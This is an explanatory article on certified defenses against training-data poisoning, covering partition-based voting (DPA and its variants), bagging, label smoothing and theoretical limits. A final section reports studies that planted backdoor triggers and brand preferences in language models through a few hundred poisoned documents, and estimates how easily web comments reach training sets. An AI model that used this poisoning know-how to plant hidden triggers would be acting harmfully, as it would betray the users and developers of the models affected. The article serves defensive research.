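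Training must also not depend on the order of the samples. Networks learn from small batches in sequence, so the same images in a different order produce a different network. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images in each partition by their pixel values and then by label. Sorting large images this way is slow, so Wang and Feizi sort by hash value instead. With two weighted sums as the hash, the chance that any two of ImageNet's 1.28 million images share a hash value is about 1 in 10¹⁷.

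Training each partition's classifier requires a fixed seed for random choices such as initial weights and image crops. Setting one seed at the start and training the partitions in sequence isn't enough, because an extra image in partition 0 would use up extra random numbers and change the ones every later partition receives. Levine and Feizi use each partition's number as its seed. Giving every partition the same seed would also be valid, but it would make the base classifiers more likely to make mistakes on the same images. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, separate seeds raised clean accuracy from 92.9% to 93.4%.

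Normalization is the easiest condition to miss. Many training programs subtract the average brightness of the training set from every image and divide by the spread in brightness. If these constants come from the whole training set, one inserted image changes them slightly for all k base classifiers, and the proof no longer guarantees that any vote stays the same. The published code that Levine and Feizi adapted used the whole training set even when it trained on a small subset, so they changed it to compute the constants within each partition. The same problem arises with class weights or a feature extractor fitted to the whole training set.

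Processing that uses only the image itself is safe. Levine and Feizi tried histogram equalization, which spreads out an image's brightness values to compensate for poor lighting. With 50 partitions on traffic signs, it raised the median certificate from 20 to 23 changes and clean accuracy from 89.2% to 91.8%.

Even with sorted data and fixed seeds, two training runs can differ because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Microsoft describes such inconsistencies between computing environments as largely unresolved. Its library RepDL, which Xie, Zhang and Chen released in 2025, removes the differences caused by rounding and order. The training example on Microsoft's code page produces the same network on different devices. Without such a library, a builder should at least turn on deterministic settings and tie each partition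 to one type of hardware. If a scheduler sends each partition to whichever machine is free, enlarging partition 0 could move partition 1 to a different machine.

A simple test catches most of these errors. Retraining on a shuffled copy of the training file should reproduce the saved weights of all k base classifiers bit for bit. Inserting one image and retraining again should change at most one base classifier.

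### When only the labels are suspect

Levine and Feizi designed semi-supervised DPA (SS-DPA) for a weaker attacker, who can flip labels but cannot insert, remove or alter images. It suits cases where a builder trusts the images but not the people who labeled them. Each base classifier may learn from every image in the training set, but it receives labels only for the images in its own partition.

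The images are useful even without labels. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on a task that needs no human labels and learns features that help with other tasks. For MNIST, Levine and Feizi used RotNet, which learns to recognize how far an image has been rotated. For the other datasets, they used SimCLR, which learns to match two altered versions of the same photograph. They trained this network once on all the images and shared its features among all the base classifiers, whereas many other semi-supervised methods would have to process the full set of images again for every partition.

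Shared features help a lot when labels are scarce. With 1,000 partitions, each CIFAR-10 base classifier has about 50 labeled photographs. Base classifiers trained on those alone averaged 23.2% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for those that also used shared features.

SS-DPA also partitions the data differently, sorting all the images by pixel value and dealing them out in turn so that every partition gets almost the same number. Flipped labels cannot change this order. The even sizes help because a classifier usually loses more from having ten fewer samples than it gains from having ten more. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, this method gave a median certificate of 645 flipped labels, compared with 606 when a hash assigned the images.

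Both the sorting and the shared features would void the certificate if the attacker could add images. One new image near the start of the sorted list would shift all the images after it into other partitions and change the features that every base classifier uses.

A flipped label counts as one change in SS-DPA because the image stays in its partition. Ordinary DPA counts it as two by definition, but this is stricter than necessary with Levine and Feizi's hash, which ignores the label and so keeps the image in its partition too. The certificate of 10 in the traffic-sign example therefore covers ten flipped labels, but only five altered images.

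### Results as shares of the training set

These are the settings with the largest median certificates. MNIST has 60,000 training images, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 and the traffic-sign dataset has 39,209.

| Data and method | Partitions | Images per partition | Clean accuracy | Median certificate | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DPA | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 insertions or deletions | 0.85% |
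| CIFAR-10, DPA | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 insertions or deletions | 0.018% |
| Traffic signs, DPA | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 insertions or deletions | 0.051% |
| MNIST, SS-DPA | 3,000 | 20 | 93.9% | 645 flipped labels | 1.08% |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 1,000 | 50 | 89.0% | 392 flipped labels | 0.78% |
| Traffic signs, SS-DPA | 400 | 98 | 95.8% | 176 flipped labels | 0.45% |

Voting works well on handwritten digits. A base classifier trained on only 20 digits, about two of each kind, is right half the time, but a vote of 3,000 such classifiers is right 93.4% of the time. Classifying photographs takes far more examples. On CIFAR-10, each base classifier was trained on 1,000 photographs and was right 56.4% of the time. Voting raised this only to 70.2%.

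The CIFAR-10 certificate for general poisoning covers one change for every 5,600 training images, or four altered images in the whole set. The clean accuracy of 70% is also low for a dataset on which unprotected networks exceed 90%. Certified accuracy falls steadily as the attack grows. With the same 50 partitions, Wang, Levine and Feizi later certified 63.2% of CIFAR-10 images against three changes, 46.4% against ten and 19.4% against 20 (*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, 2022).

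If the images can be trusted, the certificate on CIFAR-10 covers 392 flipped labels instead of nine insertions or deletions, and clean accuracy is much better. The gain on MNIST is small because a classifier trained on 20 raw digits can already cast a useful vote. SS-DPA therefore suits a builder whose photographs come from a reliable source but whose labels don't. Its certificates don't apply if the photographs come from the open web.

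Each network trains quickly because it sees little data. The 50 CIFAR-10 networks took about 1.5 minutes each on one graphics card, or 75 minutes in total. The 3,000 MNIST networks took about 13.5 hours, but training them in parallel can shorten this. Each prediction, however, requires running every network.

### A separate budget for every image

Each certificate assumes that the attacker aims the entire attack at a single test image. A real attacker can poison the training set only once, and the poison that changes one answer may not change another. A median certificate of nine therefore doesn't mean that one set of nine poisoned images would change half of the test answers.

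Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under a single shared attack. Wang and colleagues give the example of two test images where an attacker can change either answer but not both. Neither image has a certificate, so certified accuracy is 0%, yet the classifier will get at least one right. For attacks that insert or remove one sample on CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, they found that 67.9% of images had individual certificates, while accuracy under the worst shared attack was at least 68.8%. For larger attacks, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, use integer programming to find the largest number of answers that one attack could change.

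A guarantee for an individual prediction matters most when an attacker has a particular target. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the example of loan and parole decisions, where a guarantee about average accuracy does little to protect the person whose case the attacker chose.

### Backdoors

DPA covers backdoor attacks only if the trigger does not fool the classifier unless the attacker has also poisoned the training data, as Wang and Feizi state. This is because a DPA certificate compares two training sets for the same input. In a backdoor attack, that input is the image with the trigger already on it, as *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) specifies.

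Suppose an attacker puts a yellow square on a stop sign. If base classifiers trained on clean data would still give "stop" 30 votes and the runner-up 9, then inserting up to ten poisoned training samples cannot make the square work as a trigger. If the square covers so much of the sign that those classifiers would already classify it as "yield", the attacker doesn't need to poison anything, and DPA offers no protection.

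Certified accuracy on ordinary test images therefore doesn't measure protection against backdoors. To check a particular trigger, a builder can add it to the test images and certify the predictions on those. The classifier can also compute a certificate for any image it receives at prediction time, but that certificate guarantees only that a classifier trained on clean data would have given the same answer for the same image, with any trigger still in it. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) develops certificates that cover changes to the training data and the test input together.

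### Bagging: random subsets instead of partitions

Two months after DPA, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) published a certificate for bagging in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. Bagging is an old method that trains each base classifier on a random selection of the training set. They draw s of the n training examples, allowing repeats, for each of about 1,000 base classifiers.

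If the attacker alters r samples, a selection misses all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. The winner is safe when its lead, as a share of the votes, is more than twice the share of selections that the attack reaches:

$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^{s}\right].$$

On MNIST with 100 samples per selection, 100 altered images affect 15.4% of the selections, so the lead must exceed 30.7 percentage points. Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of the test digits at this attack size. They also proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about how the base classifiers learn.

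Bagging counts an altered image as one change because the image replaces the original and affects only the selections that included the original. DPA counts it as two, so bagging's result for 100 altered images should be compared with DPA's result for 200 changes. Using DPA with 1,200 partitions, Wang and colleagues certified 86.5% of MNIST digits against 200 changes. They certified 92.1% against 100 changes, which is slightly higher than bagging's result but covers only 50 altered images.

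The same caution applies to CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues report that DPA certifies 46% of images against ten poisoned samples and 34% against 20, using the better number of partitions for each. Bagging and a related random method each certify less than 40% against ten and less than 25% against 20. These figures favor DPA against insertions. But ten altered images count as 20 changes for DPA, so its 34% should be compared with bagging's "less than 40%", and that comparison doesn't settle which method is better against altered images.

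Unlike DPA, bagging has to estimate vote shares from a sample of classifiers, so its certificates can be wrong. Jia and colleagues limit the chance of any wrong certificate among 10,000 test images to 0.1%. But a deployed classifier has no fixed number of inputs, and Wang and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one wrong certificate grows with use.

DPA loses little by fixing its partitions in advance. Levine and Feizi calculated the effect of flipping 200 of 60,000 labels when each base classifier trains on 50. The flipped labels reach at most 16.7% of the classifiers with fixed partitions, compared with 15.4% with random selection.

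However, bagging's proof allows randomness in training, so the builder doesn't have to sort data or fix seeds. Bagging can also use features from a network trained on other data, provided that nobody has poisoned that network. Using such features significantly raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Smoothing the labels

The earlier certificate for flipped labels came from Rosenfeld and colleagues, who applied randomized smoothing to the training labels. Each vote comes from a classifier trained after flipping each label with probability q. With two classes, if the winner has a share p of the votes, the answer is safe against

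$$r = \frac{-\ln\left(4p(1-p)\right)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

flipped labels, rounded down.

This formula makes sampling impractical at low noise. With q = 0.1, even 10,000 unanimous classifiers would certify only one flipped label at 95% confidence. Certifying 100 would require the losing class to have at most about 1 vote in 10¹⁵³. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore calculate a bound on the vote share without training any noisy classifiers. They use a linear classifier on fixed features, whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels. When the labels are flipped at random, the output is a sum of independent random terms. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, then limits the chance that this sum lands on the wrong side, however small that chance is. The resulting certificate has no sampling error, and certifying an image takes about as much time as classifying it.

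On CIFAR-10, label smoothing certified half of the test images against 175 flipped labels, or 0.35% of the training set, compared with 392 for SS-DPA. Levine and Feizi, like Rosenfeld and colleagues, trained linear classifiers on SimCLR features there, so SS-DPA's ability to use deep networks as base classifiers probably doesn't explain the difference. On MNIST, label smoothing couldn't certify most digits against even 200 flips, and SS-DPA's lead was more than 400 flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues used 30 simple statistical components of each image, while SS-DPA used a trained network, so that lead reflects both the features and the voting method.

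When the classes are easy to separate and the training images can be trusted, each base classifier needs very few labels. To tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, Levine and Feizi first sorted the images into two clusters without using labels, then gave each of 13,007 base classifiers a single labeled digit. Each classifier only has to decide which cluster is "1" and which is "7". The classifiers' vote was right on 95.5% of test digits, and every correct answer was certified against 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the training set. Label smoothing had a similar clean accuracy, 94.5%, but its certificates covered at most 2,000 flips.

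## Choosing the number of partitions and knowing the limit

Deep partition aggregation (DPA) requires choosing the number of partitions, k. To certify a prediction against r changes to the training set, the winning class needs a lead of about 2r votes, or 2r/k of the total. For ten changes, the lead has to be 40% of the votes with 50 partitions but only 8% with 250. However, with 250 partitions, each base classifier learns from a fifth as much data as with 50, so it makes more mistakes and the lead shrinks.

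Wang and colleagues measured both effects.

| Data | Partitions | Images in each | Accuracy of one base classifier | Clean accuracy of the vote | Certified at 10 changes | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.2% | 70.2% | 46.4% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.8% | 44.3% | 125 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 74.5% | 88.8% | 74.2% | 25 |
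| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 34.7% | 55.6% | 38.2% | 50 |

On CIFAR-10, 250 partitions certify slightly fewer images than 50 against 10 changes, but many more against 20 (34.0% versus 19.4%). Their clean accuracy is 14 points lower. On traffic signs, 100 partitions are a poor choice for almost any attack size. Each base classifier has only about nine training images for each of the 43 kinds of sign, and 100 partitions certify more signs than 50 only at about 24 changes, where both certify fewer than one in five.

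### Finite Aggregation: reusing each sample

DPA's certificate assumes that every poisoned sample turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. Finite Aggregation, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022, makes each sample affect several classifiers. Their votes often differ, so some of the poisoning affects classifiers that weren't voting for the winner.

1. Choose k as in DPA, and a second number d. Use a hash to split the training set into k × d small buckets.
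2. Copy each bucket into d of k × d training sets, following a pattern fixed in advance. Each training set receives d buckets, or 1/k of the data, the same share as in DPA.
3. Train one base classifier on each training set and return the most common answer.
4. For each rival class, work out how much damage a poisoned sample in each bucket could do. Count 2 for every classifier trained on the bucket that votes for the winner, 1 for every one that votes for a third class, and 0 for every one that already votes for the rival.
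5. Add up the damage for the r most damaging buckets. If the total is no more than the winner's lead over the rival, or the lead minus one when the rival would win a tie, the rival cannot win with r changes. If this holds for every rival, r changes are certified.

Suppose six DPA classifiers vote cat, bird, cat, dog, cat, deer. One poisoned sample can turn a cat vote into a bird vote, which leaves the two classes tied at two votes each. DPA breaks ties in favor of the lower class number, which in CIFAR-10 is bird's, so bird wins and the certificate is zero.

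With d = 2, Finite Aggregation trains 12 classifiers. Suppose their votes repeat the same sequence twice, and each bucket goes to two neighboring classifiers. Every bucket then reaches exactly one classifier that votes for cat. In the worst case, a poisoned sample changes one cat vote and one dog or deer vote to bird, so cat's lead over bird falls from 6–2 to 5–4. Cat still wins, so the prediction is certified against one change.

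For the same set of votes, this rule never gives a smaller certificate than DPA does, because DPA in effect counts 2 for every classifier that a sample reaches. The gains are modest. On CIFAR-10, with d = 32 and k = 50, certified accuracy rose by 3.9 points to 50.3% at 10 changes, and by 0.6 points to 19.9% at 20 changes. The certificate grew for about 38% of the images, by an average of 1.2 changes. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

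The method requires training and running d times as many networks as DPA. For k = 250 and d = 16, that means training 4,000 CIFAR-10 networks, which takes about 47 hours on one graphics card, compared with three hours for DPA.

As d grows without limit, Finite Aggregation becomes a form of bagging in which each sample has a 1/k chance of entering any given training set. The usual bagging certificate uses only the overall vote lead. Finite Aggregation also uses the votes of the classifiers each sample reaches, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains its larger certificates.

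### Run-Off Election: a second round of voting

In DPA, a classifier that votes for neither of the two leading classes adds nothing to the winner's lead. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) makes use of these classifiers by adding a second round. After an ordinary vote, every classifier chooses between the two leading classes by comparing the scores it gave them. A neural network already computes a score for every class, so the second round requires no further training.

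Suppose seven base classifiers give cat three votes, dog two, deer one and horse one. DPA certifies nothing, because moving one vote from cat to dog makes dog the winner. But if the classifiers that voted for deer and horse both scored cat above dog, cat wins the run-off by 5 to 2, and would still win by 4 to 3 if the attacker moved one vote.

The certificate has to cover two other routes as well.

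- **Eliminating cat in the first round.** Two classes must overtake it. If the attacker moves one vote from cat to deer, then cat, deer and dog have two votes each, and cat advances because it has the lowest class number. The attacker therefore needs at least two changes.
- **Replacing cat's opponent.** The attacker can move a vote from dog to deer, so that deer enters the run-off instead. Deer then has to beat cat. If cat would also beat deer and horse by at least 5 to 2, one change isn't enough.

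Every route takes at least two changes, so the method certifies one.

The first route is the hardest to calculate in general, because the attacker has to divide the effort between two rivals. Moving a vote from the winner to one rival reduces the winner's lead over that rival by two and over the other by one. Let i and j be the two leads, adding one to a lead if the winner would also win a tie, and counting a negative lead as zero. The number of changes needed is

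$$M(i,j) = 1 + \min\{M(i-1,\,j-2),\; M(i-2,\,j-1)\}$$

when i and j are both at least 2, and otherwise half of the larger one, rounded up. In the example, the leads over dog and deer are 2 and 3, and M(2, 3) is 2.

The table shows the largest gains in certified accuracy that the two papers report, in percentage points.

| Method added | Added to | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Extra training |
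|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite Aggregation | DPA | 3.05 | 3.87 | 4.77 | 32 times as much |
| Run-Off Election | DPA | 4.73 | 3.14 | 3.18 | none |
| Run-Off Election | Finite Aggregation | 4.79 | 4.73 | 3.54 | none |

Run-Off Election helps most against large attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, adding it to plain DPA certified more images than Finite Aggregation did at 15 or more changes, with 1/32 of the training. Against small attacks, it can lose a fraction of a percentage point of certified accuracy, because the second round includes classifiers that are unreliable for the image. For most builders, it's a better first addition to DPA than Finite Aggregation.

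Rezaei and colleagues also tested an anonymous reviewer's idea of training several networks on each partition and averaging their scores. The proof still holds because the networks in a partition cast one vote together. They report that this method, combined with Run-Off Election, raises certified accuracy by up to 27 points over Finite Aggregation. That gain comes from CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions and 32 networks per partition, where certified accuracy at 20 changes was 47.6%, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation. With 16 networks per partition, the same method reached only 27.5%. This 20-point difference is hard to explain, because going from 16 to 32 networks made almost no difference on traffic signs. The run-off itself added at most 3.7 points to the averaged networks. It is safer to plan on a gain closer to the eight points measured with 16 networks.

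### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how large certificates can become. The conjecture is that if even the best learning method needs n clean samples to classify a particular input reliably, no method trained on N samples can withstand more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. Beyond that number, an attacker could make the classifier no more accurate than a random guess.

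The intuition comes from drawing n samples at random from a training set of N, where n is the number of clean samples an input requires. If N/n samples are poisoned, the draw contains one of them on average, so a learner can't rely on all n being clean. For a training set of 50,000 and an input that requires 1,000 clean samples, N/n is 50. The number n differs between inputs. A handwritten 1 is easier to learn than an 8 or a 9, which look more alike, so it should require fewer clean samples and be harder to attack.

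Wang and colleagues support the conjecture with an argument about two possible data sources for which the same input has different correct answers. Let δ be the total variation distance between the sources, the largest difference between the probabilities they give the same event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ samples to tell the sources apart. An attacker who changes a share δ of the training set can make data from one source look exactly like data from the other, and then no method can tell which answer is right. If δ is 1%, a learner needs on the order of 100 clean samples, and the attacker has to change about 500 of 50,000 samples, which is again N/n.

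They prove the conjecture in three simplified settings.

- **Naming clusters.** The learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn each group's label. With 100 groups, it needs on the order of 100 samples, and the attacker has to poison about 1% of the training set.
- **Memorizing unrelated inputs.** Nothing learned about one input helps with another. With m inputs, the learner needs on the order of m samples, and the attacker has to poison a share of about 1/m.
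- **Bell-curve clouds.** The samples of each class form a round cloud around an unknown center, and the right answer is the class with the nearest center. The attacker replaces samples of the second-nearest class so that its center appears to be closer.

Each proof excludes learners that ignore the training data, since no poisoning can affect a classifier that always answers "cat".

The conjecture assumes a strong attacker who knows the true distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove samples. Someone who can only add images to a public collection, without knowing the rest of the data, may need many more poisoned samples. The conjecture therefore limits worst-case guarantees, but a defense may withstand larger attacks in practice.

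A later theorem, from *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025), is consistent with this limit. It applies to learners that choose from a set of classifiers with VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. For any learner, there is a data distribution on which an attacker who poisons a share η of the training set can add error on the order of √(dη). This error becomes large as η approaches 1/d. The conjecture predicts the same share, because in standard learning theory the number of clean samples needed for a fixed accuracy is roughly proportional to d. However, the theorem concerns average error, while the conjecture concerns each input.

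If the conjecture is true, DPA is optimal up to a constant factor, because the number of changes it certifies and the conjectured limit both grow in proportion to N/n, where N is the number of samples and n is the number in each partition. When the right class leads by a share m of the votes, DPA certifies about mN/(2n) changes. With 50,000 samples, partitions of 1,000 and a lead of 40%, it certifies ten. The same reasoning applies to Finite Aggregation.

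This optimality has limited practical meaning because the constant is unknown, and the difference between ten changes and 50 would matter a great deal to a builder. DPA is also optimal only when its base classifiers use the most data-efficient learning method possible, and nobody knows what that method is for photographs. If a builder's networks need 1,000 images, the best possible method might need only 50, which would make the limit 20 times as high.

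### Larger certificates from better learners

If the conjecture is right, builders should look for base classifiers that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment, a set of ready-made recipes for distorting training images, such as by rotating them or changing their colors. With these recipes, CIFAR-10 base classifiers matched their earlier accuracy using half as many images, and traffic-sign classifiers did so using a quarter to a third as many.

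Wang and colleagues could therefore use more partitions without making the base classifiers less accurate. At similar levels of certified accuracy, DPA then tolerated attacks roughly twice as large on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as large on traffic signs. These gains are much larger than those from better voting rules.

Wang and colleagues changed the training schedule as well as the augmentation, though they credit the gain to augmentation alone. They trained the new CIFAR-10 networks for 600 passes over the data instead of 200, in batches of 16 images instead of 128, and with a lower learning rate. They trained the traffic-sign networks for 1,000 passes. Some of the improvement may come from these changes, so reproducing it may require the same schedule as well as the same augmentation.

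AutoAugment finds its recipes by searching for those that work best on a particular dataset. Running that search on the whole training set would void the certificate, as whole-set normalization does. Using a recipe from a different dataset avoids the problem. The ImageNet recipe worked on CIFAR-10 about as well as CIFAR-10's own, and the traffic-sign networks used a recipe made for photographs of house numbers.

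The conjecture also implies that a defense can beat DPA by a wide margin only if it contains a more data-efficient learner. Jia, Cao and Gong had published a defense that seemed to do so. It classifies an image by a vote among the training images most similar to it. On CIFAR-10, it tolerated far more poisoned samples than DPA when low clean accuracy was acceptable.

Wang and colleagues traced the advantage to how the defense measures similarity. It compares images by the directions of the edges in each small region, using a formula that requires no training. They then ran DPA with base classifiers that use the same formula. Each classifier takes a vote among the training images within a set distance and abstains if there are none. This made DPA's certificates about as large as those of the nearest-neighbor defense. In this case at least, the difference came from the learner and not from how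 the votes were combined.

### A test on ImageNet

Most tests of DPA use small datasets. Wang and Feizi tested it on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with up to 16 partitions. They first reduced the computation required. A base classifier trained on a fraction of the data doesn't need a full-sized network, and the computation in most networks grows with the square of their width, the number of features in each layer. Dividing the width by the square root of k should therefore let k networks together use about as much computation as one at full width.

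| Partitions | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Accuracy of one base classifier | Clean accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defense) | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds | 32.9% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| 7 | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds | 18.6% | 26.0% |
| 9 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds | 15.4% | 23.6% |
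| 16 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds | 10.9% | 18.3% |

Training took less time than training a single network. Classification took up to six times as long, partly because the final layer has to produce 1,000 class scores no matter how narrow the network is. Tasks with fewer classes should come closer to the expected saving.

The main obstacle is accuracy. Splitting the data into three partitions lowers it by 17 percentage points, and even a unanimous vote among three classifiers can certify only one change. With 16 partitions, the vote is 18.3% accurate and can certify at most eight changes in 1.28 million images. The narrower networks explain little of this loss, since a single network of the width used for four partitions was still 50.7% accurate when trained on all the data.

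Accuracy falls less on easier tasks. If an answer counts as correct whenever the right class is among 100 guesses, accuracy falls from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 partitions. DPA may therefore suit large datasets with a few broad classes.

In the table, voting improved on a single base classifier by only three to eight points, so the accuracy of one base classifier slightly underestimates the final accuracy. A builder can therefore choose k quickly by training one network on 1/k of the data for several values of k and keeping the largest k that is still accurate enough. Training one network takes about 12 minutes for k = 16. Wang and Feizi describe the resulting k as a data-to-complexity ratio, the size of the training set divided by the number of samples that one classifier needs.

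DPA also weakened real attacks that were far too large for any certificate to cover. In the backdoor attack with 32 poisoned images, the trigger sent 70.3% of test images to the attacker's chosen class without a defense, but only 22.5% with 16 partitions. A subtler attack, with a trigger of one black pixel and 1,281 poisoned images, succeeded on 67.4% of images without a defense, 15.5% with three partitions and 0.4% with 16.

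The certificate doesn't explain this, because most partitions contained poisoned images. With 16 partitions, each had about 80 of the 1,281. A partition has the same share of poisoned images as the whole training set, but fewer of them. Wang and Feizi found that a network can memorize a small number of poisoned images without learning to respond to the trigger in new ones, which they call poisoning overfitting. Whether this protects the network depends on the attack. Even with 16 partitions, the larger trigger, a 16-by-16-pixel square, succeeded on 97.3% of images when the attacker poisoned 384 training images. An attacker who knows about the defense could also design poison that generalizes from fewer examples.

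### When one flipped label isn't enough

DPA assumes that one poisoned sample can change any base classifier's vote. This is nearly true when a classifier learns from 20 images, but far too cautious when it learns from 5,000. DPA's formula therefore favors splitting the data into many small partitions, even if a few large ones would be just as hard to poison.

EnsembleCert, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues published in 2026, replaces this assumption with a calculation for label-flipping attacks. For each base classifier and each class, it finds the minimum number of flipped labels that would change the classifier's vote to that class. It then looks for the set of vote changes that makes the winning class lose with the fewest flipped labels in total.

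Suppose five base classifiers vote on an image, four for cat and one for dog.

| Classifier | Vote | Flips to change it to dog | Cheapest change to another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 4 | 12 (deer) |
| B | cat | 10 | 3 (frog) |
| C | cat | 11 | 3 (horse) |
| D | cat | 12 | 12 (deer) |
| E | dog | – | 12 (deer) |

Suppose also that every change not shown takes at least 12 flips. Given a lead of three votes, the ordinary formula certifies one flip. Changing A and B to dog would make dog the winner, but it takes 14 flips. An attack that changes A to dog, B to frog and C to horse takes only ten, and leaves cat with one vote and dog with two. No combination with fewer flips works, so the certificate is nine flips.

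This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a shopper tries to get the most value within a budget. Here, each partition has a few possible vote changes, each requiring a certain number of flips. Changing a vote from cat to dog narrows the gap between them by two, and changing it from cat to another class narrows it by one. The program finds the selection that closes the gap with the fewest flips, repeats this for every rival class, and subtracts one from the lowest total.

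It can ignore the other classes while checking whether dog overtakes cat. If a third class ends up ahead of both, cat has lost anyway, and the check for that class will find an attack that is no larger. For each rival, this shortcut reduces the computation from exponential to roughly the square of the number of partitions.

On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified robustness to a median of 219 flipped labels with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report this as a 26.5% gain from using fewer partitions. The ordinary formula could never certify more than five flips with 10 partitions. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. In a test of telling 1s from 7s, a single classifier with no partitioning still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best partitioned version had fallen to zero. Mohgaonkar and colleagues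 therefore question whether partitioning makes a classifier more robust or only makes its robustness easier to prove.

The 26.5% gain depends on the base classifiers being strongly regularized, meaning a penalty during training kept them from fitting individual labels closely. With weak regularization, a few label flips could change a base classifier even when its partition was large, and the median certificate grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions. The trend reversed at an intermediate regularization strength.

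Despite the gain, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' median of 219 flips is well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi certified using 1,000 partitions and image features from the same pretrained network. The 219 is also calculated over correctly classified images only, which makes it larger, while the 392 covers all test images. EnsembleCert improves on the older results at very large attack sizes. A single unpartitioned classifier kept some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, while a vote of 1,000 partitions can't certify more than 500 by the ordinary formula.

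The main results apply to infinitely wide networks, because their behavior is simple enough to calculate. When such a network trains with a squared-error loss, its score for each class is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the images. An attacker can change an answer with the fewest flips by flipping the most influential labels first, so a program can find that number by sorting the labels by influence and counting. A real network comes closer to this behavior as its width grows, but the certificate isn't a strict proof for a network of any finite width.

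Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested an ordinary linear classifier, using a looser method to bound the effect of flipped labels. EnsembleCert again certified many more images than the ordinary formula. The calculation was so slow that they tried it only on CIFAR-10 with a few partitions. Certification with infinitely wide networks takes about five seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 50 partitions and almost two minutes with 500.

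EnsembleCert doesn't yet help against attackers who can insert images. A flipped label changes the sum by an amount the program can calculate in advance, but an inserted image can look like anything and also changes the weights of the other images. Certifying against insertions still means assuming that one poisoned sample can change a vote, so large certificates still require many partitions.

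## Applying poisoning certificates to language models and to data collected over time

Whether a DPA certificate for nine or 500 poisoned samples is enough depends on how many samples an attack needs and how many an attacker can place in the training data. Researchers have recently estimated both numbers for language models, which are trained on text that almost anyone can post online.

### How many documents an attack needs

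Earlier studies assumed an attacker who controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which is a very large amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The standard training set had about 20 tokens, or word pieces, per parameter, a ratio commonly used to make the best use of computing power. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

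The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but at none of them with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model that calls software tools, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data.

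Writing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behavior. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models or more harmful behaviors. The main experiments also stopped before the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In smaller tests, fine-tuning on examples of correct behavior removed most of the language-switching backdoor.

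Later studies found different results on how well poison survives that training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor planted only in the pretraining data can survive clean later training, and does so more often in larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over its rival and found that larger models kept less of it after instruction tuning. The studies planted different behaviors by different methods, so neither settles the question for poison in general.

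An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text posted in the comment sections of web pages would end up there. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page attempted, so placing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting.

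### Comparing a fixed count with a certificate

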